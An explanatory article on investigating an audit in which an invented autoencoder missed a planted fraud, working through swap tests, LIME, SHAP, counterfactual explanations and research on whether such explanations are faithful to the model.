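Amendments to two other paragraphs of AS 1215 take effect on 15 December 2026, but they leave the 14-day limit alone.

If an auditor later learns that the team may not have carried out a procedure, the PCAOB requires persuasive evidence that it did, and a spoken explanation alone is not enough. A partner who remembers that the detector "came back clean" would also need evidence such as a log of the run.

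Firms may also discard central records sooner than the audit file. QC 1000, a new US standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work, takes effect on 15 December 2026. In September the PCAOB (2026) cut the time firms must keep their quality-control records from seven years to five. The SEC has since approved the amendments, as Prickett (2026) reported in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation comes into force*. A firm that kept a tool's certification records only as part of its quality-control system could therefore discard them while it still had to keep the audit files that relied on the tool.

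### A list of candidate causes

Once investigators can reproduce the error, they need a list of possible causes. The FRC's 2026 guidance is a good starting point. It covers generative and agentic tools, but it counts anomaly detectors among the components such tools can contain, and most of its categories also fit a standalone detector. The FRC wrote the guidance to help firms prevent errors, so using it to investigate one goes beyond its original purpose.

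| Candidate cause | What it could mean in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Component performance | The network learned the repeated entries as normal, or the firm's central team set the threshold too high |
| Combination of components | The ledger software writes the day first and the detector reads the month first, so an entry of 1 July goes in as 7 January |
| Human input | The team uploaded an incomplete extract or chose an unsuitable setting |
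| Information quality | The tool drew on a database with out-of-date account descriptions |
| Misuse of a sound output | The team took the absence of a flag as proof that an entry was genuine |
| Non-compliant methodology | The firm's audit manual let the detector replace tests that auditing standards require |

How a fault is classified can depend on how the data reached the tool. The FRC treats a bad extract as human input if a person uploads it, but as information quality if the tool fetches it from a database. Faults in a model's training data come under component performance. The invented detector trains on the same ledger it checks, so an investigator should record which use caused the trouble. Saying that the data was misleading because it contained false entries would explain nothing, since the tool was meant to find such entries.

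The last two rows matter because they cover audits that failed even though the tool did what it should. In the FRC's example of a tool that picks out risky contracts, one danger is that auditors wrongly believe they have no responsibilities for the contracts it did not pick. They must stay alert, while testing the selected contracts, for signs that the others are riskier than expected. In a methodology failure, the team follows its instructions correctly, but the firm has overestimated how much assurance the tool provides.

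Investigators should add two possible causes to the list. One is deception by the manager, who may have designed the entries to look ordinary or forged the supporting documents. The other is that nothing malfunctioned, and the miss was one of those the tool's error rate predicts. Several causes can be present together, so finding one is not a reason to stop looking.

### Replacing one part at a time

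The FRC suggests that firms may test a tool's components separately during certification to find weak ones. A swap test applies this idea after an error. The investigators start from the frozen rerun, replace only one component or input with a version they have reason to trust, and see whether the output changes.

In the invented case, the investigators first replace the data extract with one taken from a backup of the ledger. The score stays at 0.42, which suggests that the original extract was not missing anything important. Next they put back the original extract and lower the threshold to 0.40. The detector now flags all 400 false entries, but also another 7,600 genuine ones. A low enough threshold will flag anything, so this result does not show that 0.50 was an unreasonable choice when the firm made it. To judge that, the investigators need to find out what the firm knew at the time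 about the consequences of each threshold.

The investigators then restore the threshold and replace the autoencoder with a nearest-neighbour detector. It also misses the fraud, since the entries most similar to each false entry are other false entries. The autoencoder may still be at fault, because both methods can miss false entries that are repeated. Replacing the detector is informative only if the investigators have reason to think the new one would handle this kind of case correctly.

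Changing one part at a time can also miss causes that work together. Suppose, in a variation on the case, that the date fault in the table was real and that the threshold should have been 0.45 instead of 0.50. Correcting only the dates raises the score from 0.42 to 0.46, which is still below 0.50. Correcting only the threshold leaves the score at 0.42, which is below 0.45. Neither correction alone gets the entry flagged, so both faults look harmless, but the detector flags the entry when both are corrected.

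Running the test in the other direction as well solves this. The investigators build a version that catches the entry, then restore the original parts one at a time. In this variation, restoring either the wrong dates or the old threshold makes the detector miss the entry again, which exposes both faults. Testing every pair of parts would also find them, but even six parts make 15 pairs.

With a language model, each version needs many runs, because the output may vary between runs of the same version. If the original tool makes the mistake in 6 of 20 runs and the altered one in 4 of 20, chance could easily explain the difference.

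## Tracing a score to the features of a transaction

Investigators can also change parts of the entry and watch the frozen detector's score, whereas swap tests change the tool and keep the entry fixed. Three common methods work this way, and none requires access to the model's weights. LIME and SHAP are feature attributions, which give each input feature a share of the score. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the entry that would have altered the result. All three are post hoc explanations, meaning that a separate program produces them afterwards instead of reading them from the model's internal workings.

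### Scoring altered copies of the entry

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the invented detector uses only three features of an entry: its amount (A), its posting time (T) and its pair of accounts (P). The investigators compare the false entry with a reference set of ordinary entries, here a random sample of the ledger that excludes the 400 known false entries.

The program then makes one altered copy of the false entry for each entry in the reference set. In every copy, a group of features S keeps the false entry's values, and the remaining features take the reference entry's values. The detector scores each copy, and the program averages the scores to get v(S).

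| Features that keep the false entry's values | Average score v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Amount | 0.40 |
| Posting time | 0.20 |
| Account pair | 0.10 |
| Amount and posting time | 0.60 |
| Amount and account pair | 0.30 |
| Posting time and account pair | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.42 |

The top row is the average score of the reference entries, and the bottom row is the false entry. When the investigators score the copies, they have to keep the original endpoints of the scale, the raw errors of 0.01 and 0.51. Otherwise a single copy with a very large error would lower every other score.

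The account pair doesn't change the average by itself or when added to the posting time. But it lowers the average from 0.40 to 0.30 when added to the amount, and from 0.60 to 0.42 when added to both other features. The pair makes an unusual amount at an unusual time look more ordinary. The network may have learned from the 400 repetitions to treat this combination as normal, but testing that requires working on the training data.

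### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, and "model-agnostic" means that the method works with any kind of model. Müller, Schreyer and colleagues (2022), in *RESHAPE*, describe it as approximating a model's local behaviour with a linear regression. No simple formula may fit the detector across the whole ledger, but one may fit it tolerably well near a single entry. The method has four steps:

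1. The program makes many altered copies of the entry.
2. The detector scores each copy.
3. The program gives each copy a weight, with more weight for copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted scores, and the coefficients of that formula are the explanation.

The table is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the original entry has a weight of 8, and the weight halves with each feature that the program replaces, to 4, 2 and 1. Let a, t and p each equal 1 if the feature kept the false entry's value and 0 if it did not. The formula that fits best is

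score ≈ 0.147 + 0.264a + 0.131t − 0.102p

The formula gives 0.44 instead of 0.42 for the false entry. It cannot match all eight rows because it assumes the account pair always has the same effect, whereas the real effect depends on the other features.

The choice of weights changes the result. With equal weights for all eight rows, the coefficient for the account pair is −0.070. If each replaced feature cuts a row's weight to a tenth, it is −0.157. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the coefficient approaches −0.18, the effect of the pair when the other two features keep the false entry's values.

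### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in the early 1950s, as part of game theory, to divide a group's winnings fairly among its players. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 method, SHAP, applies them to machine learning. It treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings, as Müller and colleagues explain.

Investigators can turn an average reference entry into the false entry one feature at a time. If they change the amount, then the posting time, then the account pair, the score goes from 0.10 to 0.40, 0.60 and finally 0.42. In this order, the amount adds 0.30, the time adds 0.20, and the pair subtracts 0.18. A different order gives different figures. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

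| Order of adding the features | Amount | Posting time | Account pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, T, P | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.18 |
| A, P, T | +0.30 | +0.12 | −0.10 |
| T, A, P | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.18 |
| T, P, A | +0.22 | +0.10 | 0 |
| P, A, T | +0.20 | +0.12 | 0 |
| P, T, A | +0.22 | +0.10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **+0.273** | **+0.123** | **−0.077** |

The general formula for feature j, where n is the number of features, is

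φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain j. The second bracket is what j adds to the group, and the first is the fraction of orders in which exactly that group comes before j. For the amount, this gives

φ_A = ⅓(0.40 − 0.10) + ⅙(0.60 − 0.20) + ⅙(0.30 − 0.10) + ⅓(0.42 − 0.20) = 0.273

The three shares add up to 0.32, the difference between the false entry's score of 0.42 and the reference average of 0.10. LIME's coefficients do not generally add up to this difference.

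Three features have eight combinations, but 20 have more than a million. The computing time for the exact calculation therefore grows exponentially with the number of features, as Eulerich (2025) points out in *Trends in Internal Auditing and Corporate Governance*, a set of university lecture slides. One remedy given in the slides is to calculate only a sample of the combinations. The shares are then estimates and can differ a little from run to run.

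### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the entry that would have changed the result. For a missed entry x, the program looks for an altered entry x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≥ 0.50

where d measures the size of the change. The investigators decide which features the program may alter and how to measure d. The program then searches, and afterwards somebody has to check that the altered entry could exist. For example, the company's ledger software may block the suggested pair of accounts.

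The table suggests starting the search with the account pair, since replacing only that feature gives the highest average score, 0.60, compared with 0.30 for the posting time and 0.20 for the amount. Suppose the search confirms that the false entry would have scored 0.72 with any other pair of accounts. The explanation is then one sentence that an auditor can understand: the detector would have flagged this entry if the account pair had been different.

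There may be other counterfactuals. If the same entry for £19,000 would also have reached 0.50, the program has to compare a new account pair with an extra £7,000, and there is no natural way to weigh one against the other. The definition of d sets their relative weight, so it partly determines which explanation the investigators see.

### Why a share does not identify a but-for cause

A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. A lawyer or regulator might ask whether the detector would have flagged the entry but for its account pair. The Shapley values seem to show that it would have missed the entry anyway, because subtracting the pair's share of −0.077 raises the score to 0.497, which is still below 0.50.

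Replacing the pair gives the opposite answer from subtracting its share. Redrawing the pair from the reference set, with the amount and posting time unchanged, gives an average score of 0.60, which is above the threshold. Subtraction gives the wrong answer because the pair's share is an average over all six orders, including three in which the pair comes before the amount and has no effect. The false entry did have the unusual amount and time, so the answer to the but-for question depends on the pair's full effect of 0.18.

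Even the average of 0.60 needs care. Suppose 40% of the reference entries use the same account pair as the false entry. Redrawing the pair then changes nothing in 40% of cases, which stay at 0.42, and raises the score to 0.72 in the rest:

0.40 × 0.42 + 0.60 × 0.72 = 0.60

The detector would flag 60% of these copies, so a but-for question has no definite answer until somebody specifies what would have replaced the pair.

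These calculations also keep the trained network fixed. If the manager had chosen another pair for all 400 entries, the network would have trained on 400 examples of that pair and might have learned to treat it as normal. Changing one entry shows how the existing network's score changes, but to find out what would have happened if the manager had acted differently, we would have to change the ledger and retrain the network. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) cites a similar warning from Awasthi that SHAP explanations come with no causal guarantees.

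### How the reference set changes the shares

Now suppose the investigators use a different reference set, made up only of genuine entries posted at the same time as the false one. Assume that amounts and account pairs vary among these entries as they do in the wider sample. Every reference entry now has the false entry's posting time, so the average without any of its other features is 0.20 instead of 0.10. Replacing the time changes nothing, and its share falls to zero. The other two shares are

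φ_A = ½(0.60 − 0.20) + ½(0.42 − 0.20) = 0.31

φ_P = ½(0.20 − 0.20) + ½(0.42 − 0.60) = −0.09

| | Random sample of the ledger | Entries posted at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the reference set | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Share of the amount | +0.273 | +0.31 |
| Share of the posting time | +0.123 | 0 |
| Share of the account pair | −0.077 | −0.09 |
| Score after taking away the pair's share | 0.497 (missed) | 0.51 (flagged) |
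| Average score after redrawing the pair | 0.60 (flagged) | 0.60 (flagged) |

The entry, the detector and the score of 0.42 are the same in both columns, but taking away the pair's share now puts the entry over the threshold. Neither reference set is wrong. The random sample helps explain why the entry scored higher than a typical entry, and the narrower set helps explain why it scored higher than others posted at that time. But somebody who wanted to play down the odd posting time could choose the narrower set and report a share of zero. Investigators can guard against this by choosing the reference set, and recording why they chose it, before they see any shares.

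The contents of the set also matter. If the investigators had left the 400 false entries in the narrower set, they might have compared the false entry largely with near copies of itself. A related problem arises with classifiers, because developers sometimes add artificial examples of fraud when real ones are scarce. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* cites a finding by Zafar and Wu that adding these examples before separating the training data from the test data distorts the reference set that SHAP uses.

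### RESHAPE and explanations for ledger data

Real detectors rarely use only three features. An entry's account field alone may take up hundreds of positions once encoded, and running SHAP on each position produces far more detail than an auditor can use. Müller and colleagues designed RESHAPE to explain an autoencoder's output field by field. They compared it with two earlier ways of applying SHAP to autoencoders: LossSHAP, which explains the error of the whole entry at once, and A-SHAP, which explains how the network rebuilt each encoded position.

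RESHAPE has three steps:

1. The program adds up the rebuilding errors of all the positions that belong to a field and ranks the fields by their total error. In the researchers' illustration, four fields have errors of 0, 50, 1 and 5, so the second field comes first.
2. For each of the worst fields, it runs SHAP with that field's error as the output to explain. This shows how every field in the entry affected the error.
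3. It sorts the fields into those that increased the error and those that offset it, and shows the auditor a ranked list.

In the invented case, the raw error of 0.22 might consist of 0.15 for the amount, 0.06 for the posting time and 0.01 for the account pair. RESHAPE could reveal that the account pair had lowered the error on the amount, even though the pair looks harmless in these totals. For a missed entry, the fields that lowered the error are more useful than those that raised it, because they indicate what made the entry look ordinary.

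Müller and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated ledger of 533,091 transactions and on 238,894 payments made by the city of Philadelphia. They encoded each transaction as 704 positions and each payment as 8,565, and planted anomalies in both. For the main comparison, each planted anomaly had one value that appeared nowhere else in the data. The researchers then scored the explanations, giving higher scores when the field containing that value ranked nearer the top.

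| Method | Simulated ledger | City payments |
|---|---|---|
| RESHAPE | 6.61 | 7.37 |
| LossSHAP | 5.25 | 6.21 |
| Fields in random order | 4.11 | 5.15 |
| A-SHAP | 2.94 | 3.41 |

A-SHAP did worse than chance. The researchers attribute this to the planted values being random, so the network could not rebuild them from the other fields. RESHAPE's lead over LossSHAP is less certain on the payments than on the ledger. On the payments, the two methods' averages were 1.16 points apart, but the results for individual payments had a spread of almost 3 points for both methods. LossSHAP was also slightly better at keeping an irrelevant field out of the top places.

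A third dataset tested unusual combinations of values. Its fields were all true or false, and some depended on others by a fixed rule, such as being true only when two other fields were both true. For all 100 anomalies that broke this rule, RESHAPE gave its top rank to one of the three fields involved. This is encouraging for fraud work, where unusual combinations matter more than single rare values. But true-or-false fields are much simpler than a ledger, and the study did not test whether auditors made better decisions with the explanations.

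As a practical compromise, the researchers used a reference set of 500 records for the ledger but only 250 for the city payments, because the payments had so many encoded positions.

### Newer studies of financial anomalies

Some recent work avoids heavy computation by using very few features. In *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, Chen and Hybinette (2026) trained an autoencoder on minute-by-minute data for options on an Indian bank-share index. Its three inputs were an option's price, the volatility implied by that price, and the speed at which the option's sensitivity to the index was changing. They could therefore calculate exact SHAP values from all eight combinations of features, as in the invented example.

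The detector raised alerts on 41 of the 209 trading days in the test year, including all ten on which India's securities regulator had identified manipulation. The other 31 alerts might be false alarms or manipulation the regulator had not identified. Chen and Hybinette found that the average SHAP profiles of confirmed and unconfirmed alerts were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions. They consider this consistent with gaps in the regulator's list, but it is weak evidence of gaps because one detector with three inputs raised all the alerts, and ordinary market turbulence could raise its error in similar proportions.

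Jadhav, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation*, address the lack of known right answers in another way. They collected five years of financial statements from 2,292 listed Indian companies and the auditors' reports on them. When their system marks a company's accounts as anomalous, it lists the figures most likely to be responsible. They check these explanations against critical remarks in the audit report, which a program picks out and links to figures in the accounts. The check therefore measures agreement with the auditors and gives an explanation no credit for finding a problem they missed. The system also works on whole sets of accounts, not single journal entries.

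### Explanations as documentation and as evidence

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in auditing* (Zhang, Cho and Vasarhelyi, 2022) discusses how different XAI techniques could help auditors meet the standards on audit documentation and audit evidence. It demonstrates LIME and SHAP on assessing the risk of material misstatement, a task that an earlier version of the paper describes as simulated.

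An attribution is more useful as documentation than as evidence. The team can record in the audit file, for instance, that it tested an entry because the amount was unusual for that pair of accounts. But audit evidence has to support a conclusion about the accounts, and an attribution shows only how the detector behaved.

In its 2025 documentation guidance, the FRC defines explainability as how far people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, and it does not ask firms to make a model's inner workings understandable. For neural networks, it accepts approximate explanations of how the inputs influence the outputs. The appropriate level of explanation depends on what the firm uses the tool for, so an explanation that is good enough for choosing follow-up tests during an audit may be too imprecise for an inquiry into one score.

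*Challenges for Leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Audit Procedures* (Gu, Duan and Vasarhelyi, 2025) lists remaining problems, including the dependence of explanations on how the data were prepared, differences between techniques, the limits of feature importance, auditors' attitudes and computing time. Another is verifying that an explanation is correct, which requires separate tests.

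### How the FRC's example uses an explanation

The FRC's example of journal testing shows how an explanation can help auditors find a problem that the explanation itself does not mention. If the firm in the example chooses a deep learning model, it adds techniques such as SHAP or LIME to show which features contributed most to an item being unusual. The firm's methodology then requires the audit team to consider why the tool selected each journal when deciding how to test it. For journals that the model flagged as unusual, the team must also understand why that assessment was reasonable and watch for signs that the tool is systematically wrong about this company.

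The flagged journals have values that are unusual for their description, but the values prove correct, which is enough to clear the flags. But if the correct values are the uncommon ones, the more common values need checking too, so the FRC's team also examines the unflagged journals and finds the wrong descriptions there.

The tool had judged the journals against a norm based partly on the wrongly described ones. The explanation "unusual value for this description" was accurate, but the comparison behind it was faulty.

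The team then records why it concluded that none of the journals was fraudulent and why it believes it found all the wrong descriptions.

### Explaining an entry that nobody flagged

The FRC's team had flagged journals to start from. In the invented case, the tool flagged none of the 400 false entries, and tools usually produce explanations only for what they flag. Lodhi (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions*, designed a tool for internal auditors at banks that scores every transaction but calculates SHAP values only for those above the threshold. Five professionals with experience in banking audit and compliance each reviewed explanations for 20 flagged transactions and gave them an average rating of 4.3 out of 5. Their ratings did not cover transactions that the tool missed. Chen and Hybinette likewise calculated attributions only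 for days with alerts.

The mathematics doesn't require this. SHAP can divide a score of 0.42 as easily as one of 0.72, if the firm has kept the trained network and the data for a reference set. The investigators could even explain all 8,000 entries in the invented ledger that scored between 0.40 and 0.50. With three features and 500 reference entries, each explanation takes up to 4,000 scorings, or up to 32 million in total. They could then start by checking the entries whose account pair had pulled the score down. That search is easy to design once the fraud has come to light and everyone knows that the account pair matters, but the team would have had no particular reason to choose it during the audit.

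An attribution can also divide a score only among the inputs that the detector received. Unless the developers built a feature that compares one transaction with another, the explanation can list only the separate fields of a single row. SHAP could give such a feature a share of the score, so *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) goes too far in arguing that SHAP is fundamentally unable to express patterns that run through a sequence of transactions.

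A second detector with a different design may then be more informative than a better explanation of the original one. On the public ledger that Gronewald and colleagues used, two simple detectors that add up how rare the value in each field is found at least one anomaly of all eight kinds within 1,386 entries. The nearest-neighbour detector found more anomalies overall in the first 1,000 entries, but it needed more than three times as many entries as the simple detectors to reach the last kind. An audit team with time for 100 entries would gain little from the longer list, but investigators looking into a £4.8m fraud have time to read further down. No list or attribution will help with an entry missing from the data extract, because the detector never scored it.

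## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. Auditors cannot judge it by reading the explanation, because they can compare the explanation only with their own idea of what makes an entry suspicious, and the detector may work differently. For example, if an explanation says that the false entry got its score mainly because of its unusual amount, it will sound just as reasonable to an auditor even if the detector ignored the amount.

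A saliency map is meant to explain an image classifier's decision by highlighting the parts of the image that supposedly mattered most. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several common kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture. They looked strikingly similar, although the edge detector uses neither the classifier nor its training data. Investigators therefore have to run experiments on the method and the model to find out whether an explanation is faithful.

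### Repeating the explanation

The easiest test is to run the same method again, because shares estimated from a sample of the feature combinations vary from run to run. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that this noise can make the estimates violate properties of exact Shapley values, such as the rule that a feature's share must not fall when its contributions to the score rise.

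Suppose that 20 runs on the frozen detector, each with a new random seed, put the account pair's share anywhere between −0.12 and +0.03. The investigators cannot then tell whether the pair lowered the score, and they need to sample more combinations. If all 20 shares lie between −0.09 and −0.06, the noise is too small to leave the sign in doubt. The next step is to repeat the runs with other defensible reference sets. The shares will change, but the investigators should be able to explain why, as they could when the posting time's share fell to zero because every reference entry had the same time.

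Investigators can also explain a few nearly identical entries and compare the explanations. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) finds that SHAP meets several stability requirements only under restrictive conditions, including a smooth model and reference data that vary continuously. Account codes are discrete, so investigators have to measure stability in a ledger rather than assume it.

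Retraining the model is a harsher test of an explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly related, like the amount of a sale and the sales tax on it, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes little more than that equally good models rank the features differently. The result doesn't rule out a faithful explanation of a single network that is never retrained.

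Passing all these checks shows only that the explanation is stable. A method that makes the same mistake every time will pass.

### Comparing methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 routinely used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The data scientists considered methods to conflict if they gave different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave features different signs. They did not expect the numbers to match, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things.

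The researchers then ran six methods on models trained on four datasets. One model was a neural network that predicted a defendant's risk score from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Sampling noise in SHAP cannot account for this, because with seven features the researchers could calculate all 128 combinations. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when the features were large regions of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

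In a separate study, the researchers showed 25 people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb to settle them, five had no way to settle them, and two tried to measure faithfulness. The sample is small, but choosing by intuition serves an inquiry poorly because it favours unsurprising explanations.

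Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, consistently agreed on tabular data. Because both methods use gradients, they may share the same faults. In the invented case, LIME and SHAP ranked the three features in the same order and gave them the same signs, so they would get full marks on all six of the researchers' measures of agreement. Yet subtracting the account pair's Shapley value gives a score of 0.497, which is too low for the detector to flag, while subtracting LIME's coefficient for the pair gives 0.522, which it would flag.

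Developers can also make explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way of training that lets developers control how much a model's explanations disagree. For a model trained this way, agreement would give investigators little evidence that the explanations are faithful.

### Randomising the model

Investigators who have the model's weights can check whether an explanation depends on those weights. Adebayo and colleagues took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation of what it learned ought to change. Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however many layers the researchers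 randomised.

Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, produced maps that still looked like the originals, and the ranking of pixels by size of effect stayed similar. But the signs of those effects became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. An auditor who sees a bar chart of sizes without signs could miss such a change.

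The researchers also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned what the digit looked like.

The invented detector has no labels to shuffle, so investigators could shuffle the account pairs among the entries and retrain the network. Each pair would be as common as before but no longer connected with particular amounts and times. If the explanation is still that the false entry's combination of amount and pair looked ordinary, the method is not detecting what the network learned about that combination.

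An explanation can fail the randomisation test even when it is true to the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the way testers draw the random weights may matter too. With ledgers, a trained network and a random one may both rebuild an enormous amount badly, so "unusual amount" could be the right explanation for both.

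Passing the random-weights test is also weak evidence that an explanation is true to the model. SHAP calculates its shares from the model's scores, so the shares will normally change when random weights change the scores, even if the original shares misled people about the trained model.

### What a share cannot reveal

If a detector uses only the amount, scores the false entry for £12,000 at 0.42, and has a reference average of 0.10, the amount's Shapley value is 0.32. That value is the same whether the score rises or falls as the amount goes above £12,000. Investigators therefore cannot conclude from a positive Shapley value that a larger amount would have brought the entry closer to the threshold.

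Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this point into a theorem. It covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. The shares must add up to the difference between the score and the reference average (completeness). If the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's share must depend only on that feature's own effect (linearity). The researchers prove that for any share and any behaviour near the entry, some model has both. Someone who sees only the share cannot then tell two such models apart. However that person interprets shares,

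specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of ruling it out when it is absent. A coin flip already reaches 1.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few.
- The reference set includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
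- The type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the entry and another way elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

This is a worst-case result over all models of a type, so it does not prove that a given SHAP explanation is misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether an attribution could be used to predict which way the output would move if a feature changed, and to tell whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets.

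If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes to the input. Anyone who can run the model can also make the change and check the score.

### When an irrelevant feature gets the credit

A separate criticism concerns exact Shapley values computed over every possible input. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) starts from the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the model's result, whatever values the other features take. It defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

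Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features.

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The task is to explain the top row. As long as the first feature is 1, the output is 1, so the second feature is irrelevant. Averaging over all four rows gives v = 0.75 with neither feature fixed, 1 with the first fixed, 1.25 with the second fixed, and 1 with both. The shares are

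φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

φ₂ = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The feature that settles the output gets nothing, and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

To find out how often an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, treating every input as equally likely. This happened for at least one input in 62% of the functions. Across all the functions, it happened for about 10% of inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranked first for fewer than two inputs in a thousand. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals occur with any number of yes-or-no features, and Létoffé and colleagues extend the examples to models with smoothly varying outputs. These results don't measure how often reversals happen in ledgers, where some combinations of features occur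 thousands of times and most never occur.

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. That goes too far unless relevance is the only thing an explanation should measure. In the example, the second feature raises the average output when the first is unknown, and its share reflects that. The criticism is stronger in an inquiry, because the but-for question is much closer to relevance than to an average. In the invented case, changing only the account pair gets the entry flagged, so the pair is relevant, yet SHAP gives it the smallest of the three shares.

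*The Explanation Game* (2025), by the same researchers, attributes the fault to the averages v(S) rather than to Shapley's formula, and proposes a repair. The repaired method sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the result and to 0 otherwise, then applies the formula as before. Irrelevant features then always get a share of zero.

Létoffé and colleagues compared this method with SHAP on 11 datasets by measuring how much the two methods' rankings overlapped. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a simple dataset about irises to 0 on handwritten digits. They see essentially no correlation between the two methods, but the gap seems to depend on the data and model, since some datasets had higher overlap. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that exact calculation is at least as hard with this repair as without it. For complex models, the program checks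 the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so an untested input could still break it.

### Changing the feature and watching the score

Investigators with the frozen detector can test a claim about a feature by changing that feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough random trials will work. The program draws n values within a distance δ of the original and scores the entry with each. If some value in that range would change the score by at least ε, the chance of detecting it is at least

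1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where L is a limit on how fast the score can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five trials give a 92% chance. If the score can change ten times as fast, the effect may be confined to a narrower range of values, and it takes 57 trials to pass 90%. Searching ten features together takes about 20,000. The account pair has no numerical scale, so the investigators can simply try every pair the company uses.

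The main danger is that a changed entry will be unlike any real one. Suppose the investigators raise the amount from £12,000 to £19,000 but leave the sales tax alone. The score may jump because the tax no longer matches the amount, even if an amount of £19,000 would not itself raise the score. When investigators change one field, they also have to change any fields that depend on it.

A new account pair may clash with the entry's description in the same way. The investigators can check this by making similar swaps in a few hundred genuine entries. If their scores also rise by about 0.30, the detector may be reacting to mismatched fields in general. The false entry would still have been flagged with a different pair, but the result would not be evidence that the network had learned something special about this pair.

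Investigators can avoid strange inputs by retraining the model without the feature, as in Remove and Retrain, a method Krishna and colleagues describe. But this requires the training data and tests a new network instead of the one that made the error. If the investigators remove the amount but leave the tax, the new network may get much the same information from the tax.

Strange inputs also make deliberate deception possible. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can build a biased model for which both methods produce misleading explanations. Many of the altered copies used to test the model don't resemble any real item, so the model can hide how it handles real items by treating those copies differently. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence.

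The hypothetical firm trained its own detector and had no reason to disguise it, but a vendor facing a claim might. Investigators can test for this by limiting the altered copies to combinations found in the ledger and checking whether the explanation changes. They should also confirm that the vendor gave them the version used in the audit.

### Planting a known cause

The most direct way to test an explanation method is to try it on a case where the investigators already know the answer. For example, they could copy the detector and add a rule that subtracts 0.30 from the score of any entry that uses a certain account pair. They could then have the method explain some of the affected entries and check whether it ranks that pair first.

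With three features, a random ranking would put the right one first a third of the time, so one success is weak evidence. Ten successes in ten trials would happen by chance about once in 59,000 attempts. The investigators should plant the rule in different features across the ten trials, because a method that always ranks the account pair first could otherwise succeed every time.

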